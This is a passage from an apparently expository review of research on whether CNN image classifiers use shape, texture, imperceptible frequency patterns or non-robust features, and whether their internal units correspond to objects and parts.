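The older ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict results may have reflected this reliance. With modern training, the same architecture keeps more than twice as much of its accuracy without local shape. Modern training does not guarantee this improvement, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 keep even less than the older ResNet-50. CLIP comes closest to people on every measure except colour.

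The features a network relies on vary with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite collections. Removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical collections; the exception was chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing the texture substantially lowered accuracy on all five satellite collections, while disrupting local shape mattered less than it did for everyday photographs. Many satellite classes, such as fields and residential areas, have no characteristic outline. Farmland seen from above is recognisable in large part by its repeating surface pattern, so a network that relies on this pattern may be using a property that helps define the class.

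### How clean are the removals?

The 80% and 28% figures are not directly comparable, because the bilateral filter removes a smaller share of the texture than the six-by-six shuffle removes of the shape. Burgert and colleagues found that the filter leaves 52% of the texture in an image, while the shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. A network could keep 80% of its accuracy on smoothed photographs because it does not need texture, or because about half of the texture remains.

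The choice of photographs also matters. Most of the 800 were pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Such pictures may well contain several strong cues, so removing any one cue would reduce accuracy less. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all of ImageNet, the average over the 1,000 classes was 62% with smoothed texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Some of the extra loss probably comes from the harder task of telling apart similar classes, such as breeds of dog. Texture nevertheless looks more important here than in the headline result. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Networks relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebra, spider's web and guacamole.

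Shuffling also has the problem of creating straight edges that were not in the photograph. To control for this, Burgert and colleagues laid the lines along the joins of a shuffled image over the intact one, which added the false edges but kept every part in its place.

| Network, eight-by-eight grid | Accuracy kept with lines only | Accuracy kept with shuffled tiles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
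| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The lines alone account for about half of the loss in the older ResNet-50 and about two thirds in the modern one, but not all of it, as Burgert and colleagues say. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so this control does not completely isolate the effect of the false edges. The 28% figure comes from a six-by-six grid, which has no such control, but with a four-by-four grid the older ResNet-50 already loses 19% of its accuracy from the lines alone.

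Modern networks may owe part of their advantage to having seen this kind of damage in training. Their training often includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and so gives the network practice at recognising objects from fragments, amid false straight edges. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues list, the modern ResNet-50 and the two ConvNeXt networks used CutMix at full strength. They kept between 61% and 65% of their accuracy when local shape was removed, while the two EfficientNets and MobileNetV3, which trained without CutMix, kept between 22% and 42%. These networks differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but Burgert and colleagues acknowledge the general concern.

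It is also unclear how much of the 28% reflects local shape. In an image made of shuffled 37-pixel tiles, only about one in fifty of the possible 33-pixel patches lies entirely within a tile. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which ignores how the patches are arranged, would therefore receive almost only patches that cross a tile boundary. The shuffle destroys medium-sized surface patterns as well as local contours. Burgert and colleagues' measure of texture records contrast within 11-pixel windows and the amount of fine detail, and it cannot exceed 100%, so it would not show the broken patterns or the added edges.

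The figures for global shape are the hardest to interpret. People keep 96.5% of their accuracy when the tiles of a three-by-three grid are shuffled, more than the older ResNet-50 does. It is more plausible that people manage with the parts that remain, since a tile 75 pixels wide can contain a whole head or wheel, than that they rely on global shape less than the network does. High accuracy after shuffling shows that an observer can recognize those photographs without global shape, but the observer may still use it when it is available.

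### Scoring each cue separately

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds faults in both the images and the score of the original cue-conflict test. People asked to name both cues in the images correctly identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures, so part of the human preference for shape may reflect textures that people could not identify. CNNs, by contrast, matched the texture more often. When they could choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they gave the texture's label for 21% of the images on average and the shape's for 4%. About three quarters of their answers matched neither cue, and the shape bias formula excludes these answers.

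Restricting the answers to a few categories can hide this. If a network's top three answers to a picture are, in order, "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and rabbit is not a permitted category, the test records "cat". The network then gets credit for recognising the cat's shape, even though "cat" was its second choice.

The formula has its own weakness, because it gives only a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A network that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures has the same shape bias, although it recognises ten times as many of each.

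To avoid these problems, Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS, an image set that tests shape and texture separately. It has 20 classes with 300 images each. Ten classes, such as hourglass and clock, have a distinctive shape and appear as white contours on a black background. The other ten, such as strawberry and brain coral, have a distinctive surface and appear as patches cut from inside the object and rearranged. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

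The score uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of classes. For each cue it is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image *i*. If the correct label comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would treat the second and third images as equal failures.

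| Network | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

On this measure, ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture. The BagNets score low on shape and high on texture, as expected from their design. CNNs with larger receptive fields tend to be more sensitive to shape.

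The separate scores also show that shape bias, because it is a ratio, can rise without a network becoming better at recognising shapes. One ResNet-50 in the comparison was trained on images with small changes designed to mislead it. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 74%, against 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50. But it was less sensitive than the ordinary network to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57).

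REFINED-BIAS does not show which cue matters more in a photograph. It tests shape on hourglasses and clocks but texture on strawberries and corals, so a network with equal scores might still weigh the two cues differently in a picture of one object. Kim and colleagues chose the classes for being easy to recognise from a single cue. When they tried less distinctive classes, shape-focused training no longer had a clear effect on the scores. The contour pictures also include local details inside the outline, and the 33-pixel BagNet's score of 0.24 suggests that small pieces of contour are sometimes enough for recognition.

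The way a picture presents shape can also greatly affect a network's performance. VGG-19 failed on nearly all of Baker and colleagues' outline drawings, but it has a shape sensitivity of 0.61 on REFINED-BIAS. Although the scores are not directly comparable, the REFINED-BIAS pictures show contours inside the object as well as around it, and come from classes with especially distinctive shapes. Failure on one set of drawings is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot use shape at all.

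Kim and colleagues also give a less convincing argument for their test. They compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that REFINED-BIAS detected a shift towards shape in all four families of training methods that they expected to produce one. The cue-conflict images detected it in only one family, and showed a slight shift towards texture in another. But agreement with expectations is weak evidence here, because a test of this sort is supposed to determine whether those methods make networks use shape more.

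### Tests that require arrangement

A network could score highly on any of these tests by using local shape. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) describes global shape as the configuration of an object's local parts. A network can resist a misleading texture without using that configuration. For example, it might ignore elephant skin on a cat and recognise the cat from the contour of one ear.

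In the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, the two animals in each pair consist of the same pieces, so a network can't tell them apart by the pieces alone. The 72 pairs are drawn from nine animals. Doshi and colleagues instructed the image-generating program to show every animal in the same black paint on a grey background, so typical fur or skin offers little help.

Doshi and colleagues used the anagrams to re-examine training methods that raise shape bias. Networks trained on stylised images had a much higher shape bias than their ordinary counterparts, but did little or no better on the anagrams. The same was true of networks trained to resist small misleading changes to images, and of networks in which only the most active units in each layer pass on their output. Across all 86 networks, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in anagram scores.

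This changes the interpretation of the rise from 22% to 81%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet makes a ResNet-50 follow texture less when the cues conflict, and the BagNet results show that the network must use features larger than very small patches. But the anagrams suggest that it still does not connect those larger features into a whole. When Doshi and colleagues mapped which parts of a cue-conflict image contributed most to a stylised ResNet-50's decision, they found small, texture-rich fragments rather than the whole object. Reliance on medium-sized parts would be consistent with all of these results and with what Farahat and colleagues found with sketches.

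Anagram scores also predict better than shape bias how much a network relies on the foreground of a photograph instead of the background. Doshi and colleagues compared both measures with a test of this reliance and found a correlation of 0.76 for the anagram score and 0.32 for shape bias. Networks that combine an object's parts thus tend to depend less on the background, though a correlation across such different networks cannot show that one causes the other.

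The evidence that standard CNNs make weak use of global arrangement is stronger than the evidence that they have a pure preference for texture, because it comes from tests with different flaws. VGG-19 succeeded with rearranged silhouettes, and the unfamiliarity of the pictures cannot explain this because it would have made the network fail. ResNet-50 failed on anagrams, and that result does not depend on shuffled tiles or on a ratio between two cues. The evidence for a pure texture preference rests much more heavily on one set of images, and the measured size of the preference changes when the background is masked or when each cue is scored separately. Networks do prefer texture in those images, but this does not show that they fail to use shape in ordinary photographs, where local contours seem to matter a great deal.

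ResNet-50 does make some use of shape, even if that use is weak. It does better than the BagNets on the anagrams, and rearranging the tiles of a three-by-three grid reduces its accuracy by 17%.

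## Do networks use image statistics that people do not notice?

People can see both texture and shape, but networks may also use regularities that people barely notice, such as faint pixel patterns that correlate with a label. Adversarial examples gave researchers a reason to suspect this. These are images with changes too small for people to notice that still make a network predict the wrong label, often with high confidence. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked how networks with this weakness could do so well on test images. They hypothesized that training and test photographs share many superficial cues, so a network can score well on both without learning any abstract concept.

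### Removing frequencies from photographs

To test this, Jo and Bengio needed pictures in which the objects stayed recognisable while the image statistics changed. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Wide stripes, or low frequencies, capture gradual changes in brightness, and narrow stripes, or high frequencies, capture fine detail. For one colour channel *X* of height *H* and width *W*, the transform gives each wave pattern (*k*, *l*) the number

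$$\hat{X}_{k,l} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{HW}} \sum_{\text{pixels } (h,w)} X_{h,w}\, \exp\!\left[-2\pi i\left(\frac{kw}{W} + \frac{lh}{H}\right)\right]$$

where $X_{h,w}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row *h* and column *w*.

Setting some of these numbers to zero and reversing the transform produces a filtered image. In natural photographs, most of the strength is in the low and middle frequencies, so a filter can remove many of the high frequencies and leave the object recognisable.

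Jo and Bengio used two filters. The radial mask keeps only the frequencies below a cut-off, which blurs the picture. The random mask deletes each frequency with 10% probability, and they applied the same one to every image. They tested both filters on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten classes such as cat and ship. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the radial mask keeps about 37% of their frequencies.

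The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between its highest and lowest error.

| Training images | Error on originals | Error on low-frequency images | Error on randomly filtered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 18.2 points |
| Low-frequency | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% | 10.7 points |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% | 28.3 points |
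| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.9 points |

The often-quoted gap of 28 points comes from a network trained on randomly filtered images. With ordinary training, the gap was 18 points. The largest gap on SVHN was about 8 points.

Depth made little difference. A 92-layer network had gaps of 20.2 points after ordinary training and 28.3 after training on randomly filtered images. Jo and Bengio do not test why. Probably, a network of any depth can rely on frequencies that the filter will later delete without making more errors on the training images.

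Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio thought the network had probably learned to tolerate these particular filters rather than learned anything abstract. They compared this to adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training images. That protects a network against the kind of attack it trained on, but not necessarily against others. Another filter might open a new gap, though they did not try one.

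These results are weaker evidence for superficial learning than the paper's conclusion suggests. The network trained on the original images still labelled 77% of the low-frequency images correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. The filters also add artefacts that were absent from its training images, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the errors. Jo and Bengio themselves call it unfair to compare a CNN with people, who have seen objects in many different conditions. They also relied on sample pictures to show that the objects remained recognisable, and did not test this in an experiment with people.

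In the first two rows of the table, the network trained only on low-frequency images had an error of 6.4% on the originals, barely more than the network trained on the originals. The high frequencies were therefore almost unnecessary for the task. But the network trained on the originals made 18 percentage points more errors when the high frequencies were removed, so it had come to depend on them, unless the filter's artefacts caused most of that increase.

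### Negative images

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, changed the brightness instead, replacing each pixel value *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − *x*, so that light areas became dark and dark areas light. This changes nearly every pixel but leaves every edge in place.

| Observer and images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on negatives |
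|---|---|---|
| CNN, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| CNN, German traffic signs | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| People, German traffic signs | 98.5% | 97.3% |

The loss of the signs' normal colours does not explain the low score, since a CNN trained and tested on greyscale signs did equally badly. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences between the collections to the variety of the training images. Birds in CIFAR-10 come in many colours, which encourages a network to ignore colour, whereas pictures of the same traffic sign are much alike. Unlike in the Fourier tests, depth helped, with accuracy on negative CIFAR-10 images rising from 38.6% for the shallowest of five networks to 47.9% for the deepest. The deepest had only nine layers, so this doesn't contradict what Jo and Bengio found with networks of 92 and 200 layers.

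Shifting and mirroring the training digits, a common way to add variety, lowered accuracy on negative images from 34.7% to 12.4% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary digits. Adding variety therefore helps only if it varies the property that differs in the test images.

Tests on negative images mainly show that networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input. A network trained only on white digits against black sees no examples showing that a black 5 on white is also a 5. It has not learned that a digit's identity does not depend on brightness, which a semantic representation requires, but it may still have learned the shape of a white 5. Brightness is also a property that people notice. The comparison with humans favored the ten participants, who had sample pictures of every sign to match against and had presumably seen such signs before.

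### Detail that people can barely see

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) looked more directly for hidden cues by splitting CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original, and a high-frequency part, in which people can make out very little. They show eight images for which a ResNet-18 labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly. Because they selected these examples, the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

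A larger radius puts more frequencies into the low-frequency part. The researchers then trained networks on only one part and tested them on ordinary images.

| Radius of the split | Accuracy after training on low frequencies | Accuracy after training on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All these networks labelled at least 93% of their own training images correctly, but those trained on high frequencies did little better than chance on ordinary images. The comparison is not quite fair, because ordinary images contain low frequencies that were absent from their training. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the missing frequencies from other images, so that both high and low frequencies are present but only one set is related to the label. A ResNet-18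 trained in this way could still fit the training images using high frequencies alone, but it generalised poorly to new images.

During training, networks seem to use low frequencies first and then supplement them with high ones, which carry finer detail. After one pass through the data, a network trained by Wang and colleagues could already label about 40% of its training images correctly from the lowest frequencies alone. They suggest that the network uses low frequencies first because doing so reduces the error fastest.

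Sensitivity to fine detail (high frequencies) explains at most part of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. If it were the main cause, reducing it should largely solve the problem. Wang and colleagues reduced it by smoothing the filters in the first layer. Under a strong attack that changed pixels by up to 3% of the brightness range, accuracy rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. With adversarial training, accuracy was 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on unaltered images.

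A small set of frequencies can also correspond to something people can see, such as texture. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for the 5% or so of frequencies from which a network best recognises each ImageNet class. They divided the frequencies into large blocks, tested random combinations, kept those that gave the lowest error, and repeated this with smaller blocks. Both CNNs and transformers could recognise some classes from these frequencies alone, but recognised almost no images from many others. Most of the sets that were enough for recognition corresponded to textures. They helped the networks on new photographs that preserved texture and hurt them on sketches and cartoons. For ImageNet, then, much of what looks like a frequency shortcut may be reliance on texture.

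### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

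$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes too small to notice:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In an invented example, features A and B both have an average *y* · *f*(*x*) of 0.3. If the worst permitted change lowers A's average by 0.1, 0.2 remains and A is robust. If it lowers B's average by 1.0, the result is −0.7, and B now points to the wrong class.

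Ordinary training rewards features only for how well they predict the label in unaltered images, whether or not people notice them. On this view, a network that uses a feature people do not notice has made no mistake by the standard of its training. The feature also works on new photographs, and fails only when someone deliberately alters an image to reverse it.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

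If non-robust features really predict the label, a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a different target class, such as cat.
2. They made a small change to the image so that an ordinary trained network labelled it "cat". To people it still looked like a dog.
3. They gave the altered image the label "cat" and repeated the process for the whole training set.
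4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection, then tested it on normal images with their correct labels.

To a person, the pictures in the collection look wrongly labelled. In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat" and every cat "frog". Restricted ImageNet, the second collection in the table, groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

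| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either collection. In the random version, the small changes may add a trace of the target's visible features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work showing that such traces can account for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule excludes this explanation, because a network that learned what dogs look like from this collection would call every normal dog "cat". Accuracy well above chance must therefore come from the features in the small changes, despite the visible ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0%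 with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule.

Unlike the Fourier and negative-image tests, this experiment evaluates networks on ordinary photographs, so unfamiliar test images cannot explain the result. It is the best evidence in this group that networks can classify images using patterns people do not notice.

Ilyas and colleagues also proposed that an adversarial example made for one network often misleads others because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. In line with this, the kinds of network that learned most from the altered images were also misled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

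Their claim that robustness can come from the data alone has held up less well. They rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on these images produced a robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way was 42.2% accurate when an attack could change each colour value by up to 3 steps out of 255, but only 2.0% accurate at 8 steps. The adversarially trained network was 83.2% accurate at 3 steps and 61.6% at 8.

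### Meaningful parts or separate artefacts?

A brittle feature, meaning one that a small change to the image can reverse, may still belong to the object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) distinguishes brittle features that are artefacts of the image collection from those that respond to small pieces of a meaningful pattern, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. Whiskers are part of the cat, but they are so faint and thin that a slight change could hide or imitate them.

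To look for such features, Springer and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that the networks learned only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should be no better than chance.

With random targets, accuracy was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. With a fixed rule, it was 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The fixed-rule result on CIFAR-10 is barely above the 10% expected by chance, but visible features lower the network's accuracy under the fixed rule, so the true overlap may be larger.

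The test also assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate non-robust features, but Crawford and colleagues found that images made this way still contain non-robust features. They explain this by saying that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, which would support Springer and colleagues. However, leftover artefacts could produce the same scores. The experiment makes it doubtful that every non-robust feature is an artefact, but it does not show how many are parts of objects.

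Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue the opposite. They reason that a truly useful feature should help with more than one learning task. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features. One training method used labels, and three did not: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then measured how well a probe could read the class from each network's activity, compared with a network trained by the same method on normal images.

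For CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under all four training methods, while non-robust features fell to 31% under the worst method. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs when both were trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

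Poor transfer is some evidence that the features are not semantic, since knowing about legs or wings should help with many tasks. But Li and colleagues use "useful" in a different sense from Ilyas and colleagues, whose claim that the features predict the labels of new photographs still holds. Poor transfer also does not prove that a feature is an artefact, because a property can help define a class without helping a network fill in hidden patches.

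### Adversarial examples without predictive features

Some adversarial examples may exploit no pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs" and regard them as blind spots of a single trained network. To identify these bugs, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. An altered image that changes the output of all five networks probably involves a feature they all learned from the data, while one that changes only the attacked network's output is probably a bug.

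They measured how much the average output of the four other networks changed, as a fraction of the normal difference between images of the two classes. In the table, a successful attack counts as a bug if this fraction was below 0.10, the loosest of their three thresholds.

| Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
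| 3 steps | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 steps | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 steps | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common among the smallest successful changes and almost absent among larger ones. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment with images designed to mislead only one network, the new networks scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with a fixed rule. Both scores are about chance, so the networks learned nothing about the classes from these alterations. The alterations also often stopped working after the small crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, with about 86% of the images returning to their original label.

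Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. The newer result shows that the proportion that do depends on the size of the change to the image. A single adversarial example is therefore poor evidence about what a network has learned from its training images.

### Interference between features

Two papers from 2025 attribute the weakness to how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so the patterns of activity that represent them must overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat", so that raising any one of them by 1 raises the "cat" reading by 0.05. Raising all 50 by 0.2 would add 50 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5 to that reading, even though nothing cat-like was added to the image.

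Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small artificial networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure. They suggest, but did not test, that the images in the mislabelling experiment teach a network about normal photographs because the small changes contain overlapping traces of useful features.

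In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on a simple artificial network from the overlaps between its features. A standard search found attacks that closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 (1 means the same direction). The researchers found similar patterns in image classifiers, but these were vision transformers, and most had an added bottleneck that forced features to overlap. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial vulnerability.

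If interference is also a major cause of adversarial vulnerability in CNNs, a network could have only meaningful features and still be vulnerable. That would weaken Jo and Bengio's initial argument that sensitivity to adversarial examples casts doubt on whether a network has learned abstract concepts.

### How much ordinary accuracy depends on hidden patterns

The mislabelling experiment shows that networks can learn from non-robust features when no others are useful. It doesn't measure how much a normally trained network relies on them when visible features are also available. Adversarially trained networks give a rough indication, because they have to avoid features that small changes to an image can reverse. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 87.8% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary one. Robust features are therefore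 enough for most of the accuracy, and using non-robust features as well adds perhaps six percentage points.

The ordinary network's accuracy nevertheless fell to 3.7% when an attack could change each colour value by three steps. By the threshold used above, about 60% of the successful attacks were not bugs. Unless interference between meaningful features explains most of these, the network gives considerable weight to patterns that it largely does not need, much as Jo and Bengio's network relied on high frequencies.

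## Do units inside the network stand for objects and their parts?

CNNs can classify photographs using patterns that people do not notice, but they also contain units that respond to dogs, wheels and aeroplanes. These units are the strongest evidence that CNNs learn semantic content. Researchers usually use "unit" to mean a whole filter with its feature map, not the filter's output at one position. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) extends the term to any single number that a network computes from its input, such as a weighted sum of several filters' outputs.

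### Pictures of what activates a unit

Zeiler and Fergus (2014) introduced two influential ways of examining units. *Dissecting Deep Learning Networks* describes how they projected the strongest feature maps back to the pixels to show which pattern had caused the response. They also covered parts of an image with grey boxes and recorded how much each feature's value changed. According to *Deep learning for computational biology*, pictures of what activates units tend to show corners and angles in the second layer, noses and eyes in deeper layers, and whole faces or cars in the deepest.

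Feature visualisation creates a new image instead of using a photograph. It searches for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \phi_{l,k}(x)$$

where $\phi_{l,k}(x)$ is the activation of unit *k* in layer *l* for image *x*. In practice, a program adjusts an image step by step to raise the activation. Unrestricted adjustment tends to produce noise, so researchers often use a second network that generates realistic images. That makes the results easier to recognise, but the second network may add details that the unit does not need.

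Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested how often people see objects in such pictures. They generated 100 images for each of about 3,300 units in AlexNet and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers answered yes for 59% of the output units, which training assigns to classes, but for only 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer. Even when people clearly see an object, the unit may respond more strongly on average to a different class. Everyone saw an object in the images for one of these convolutional units, and the label was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most did show a dog, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

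### Object detectors in a network that learned only scenes

Training on object labels directly favours representations of objects. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a network with AlexNet's design that was trained only on scene labels. Each of its 2.4 million training photographs was labelled with one of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery.

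They first looked for the objects that the network needed to recognize a scene. They took photographs in which people had outlined the objects and repeatedly removed the object whose loss least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. A bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom images, a bookcase in 96% of the bookstore images and paintings in 81% of the art gallery images.

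Zhou and colleagues examined single units by showing crowd workers the 60 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions marked. The workers named the common theme and picked out images that did not fit it. In the last pooling layer, which has 256 units, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The number of units responding to an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguished one scene from another (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). Another 115 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues accept that the network may combine objects with textures or parts.

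### Scoring units against labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced most of this human judgement with an automatic score. Their method treats each unit as if it were a small segmentation network:

1. Collect images in which people have labelled regions with concepts. The collection had 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.
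2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
3. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
4. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and mark the area above that level.
5. Calculate the IoU between the marked areas and each concept's labelled regions, taking all the images together, and give the unit the label of the best match. If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector.
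6. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector.

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. If the marked areas and the labelled cars each covered 1,000 pixels, they would need to overlap by only 77 pixels to pass. In one set of results from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the method originated, 48 of a layer's 256 units passed, and the two "car" units had an IoU of 0.06. Scores are low partly because the method marks only about 0.5% of the positions for each unit. For a concept that fills 10% of the positions, even a perfectly placed area would have an IoU of only 0.05.

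In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) labelled images with a segmentation network instead of using human labels, and marked the 1% of positions where each unit was most active. They applied the method to a VGG-16 trained to name 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer object classes (28) but slightly more parts (25). The labels contain errors, since the segmentation network's mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) on objects was only 23.4%.

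One unit matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9%, although the network had never had an "aeroplane" label. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not trained on. They used a threshold on the unit's peak activation to separate aeroplanes from other objects, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on aeroplanes and on everything else, so guessing would give 50%.

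Such matches would mean little if random mixtures of units matched concepts equally well. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the activity of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which turned each unit into a weighted mixture of the original ones. The rotation loses no information, and later layers could reverse it, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single units therefore match concepts better than random mixtures do. The test also shows that a network can classify equally well without units that match concepts, so their absence would not prove that it lacks information about objects.

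Network Dissection's labels are least reliable in early layers. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes early units that seem to detect curves, boundaries or eyes, but Network Dissection often labels them with weakly correlated objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect.

### Switching units off

A unit can match a concept without affecting the network's answer. Bau and colleagues tested for an effect by setting units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to distinguish ski resorts from other scenes. The top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered balanced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.

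| Units switched off, of 512 | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| *Guessing* | *50%* | *0.27%* |

Results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered balanced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

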